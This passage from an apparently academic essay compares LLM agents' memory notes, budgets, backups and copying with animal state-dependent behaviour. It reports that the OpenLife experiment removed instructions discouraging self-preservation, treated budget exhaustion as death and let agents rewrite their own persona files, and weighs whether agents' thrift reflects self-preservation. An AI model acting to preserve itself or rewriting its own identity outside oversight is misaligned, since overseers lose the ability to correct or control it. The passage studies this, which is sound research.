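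Liu (2026), in *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture*, deliberately built such a loop. Each agent has a table of probabilities for moving between moods such as calm and impulsive, and its reflections on its own actions change the table. In simulations, identical agents developed distinct, stable tendencies only when their reflections changed the table. The main simulations contained no language model, so they show that such a loop can work, but they don't show that agents which only keep notes have no such loop.

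The comparison with animals is weakest on costs and benefits. In the models of sections 2 and 3, an animal changes its behaviour because a different action has become better for it. The 50 agents on the social network had no goal, so their notes could not make one action better for them than another. The notes changed what they did because a language model tends to produce text that is consistent with the text it receives.

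Some notes do meet the definition. If an agent with a task writes down how to use a certain tool, that tool becomes easier to use again, just as practice makes responding easier in the 2008 model. This gives the agent a reason to keep its habits, but only relative to a goal someone has set.

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six agents internet access and a monthly budget that shrinks whenever an agent calls its model. An agent that spends everything stops running, which the researchers treat as death. In the early weeks, one agent used up most of its daily budget because its program woke it every few minutes at night, only for it to go back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval between wakings and later let agents set it themselves. The agents can also rewrite the files that describe who they are, so their behaviour can change even the persona prompt.

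The budget limits what an agent can do, shrinks with every action and carries over from one day to the next, as an animal's energy reserves do. But the experiment had no control group, and the researchers repaired failures and added new abilities while it ran. They also removed standard instructions that discourage self-preservation, so the experiment's design may explain the agents' thrift as much as scarcity does. A better test would be to give agents with identical notes different budgets and see whether those with larger budgets take fewer risks because they have more to lose, as asset protection predicts.

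### Erasing and copying

An operator can return an agent to the model and persona it started with by deleting its notes and conversation. Any difference that depended on the agent's past is then lost, unless traces of it remain in other agents or in the agent's accounts. An animal can't be separated from its past so cleanly. Early hunger, for example, may affect its behaviour long after its weight has recovered (section 7).

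An operator can copy one agent's notes to a thousand others, all of which then act on a past that only one of them had. An animal can pass on fat reserves only by giving some up, and it can't pass on fighting experience unless the other animal learns for itself. Biologists can therefore usually assume that a body and its state stay together. They need this assumption to calculate repeatability, because they have to know which tests belong to the same individual.

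With agents, the researcher has to decide what counts as the same individual. After the exchange between Leonard and Jacquelynn, both had changed their behaviour overnight if we identify individuals by persona, but each had kept much of its behaviour under a new name if we identify them by their past. Mary went by their past in her messages, but a researcher testing persona prompts would reasonably go by persona. Repeatability for agents means little unless the researcher reports which parts of the agent stayed the same between tests.

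Backups also change how much an agent can lose. If an operator keeps one, an agent that runs out of money can restart with everything it had written when the backup was made, whereas an animal cannot recover from death. Whether such an agent benefits from caution then depends less on how much it has built up than on how recently someone saved a copy.
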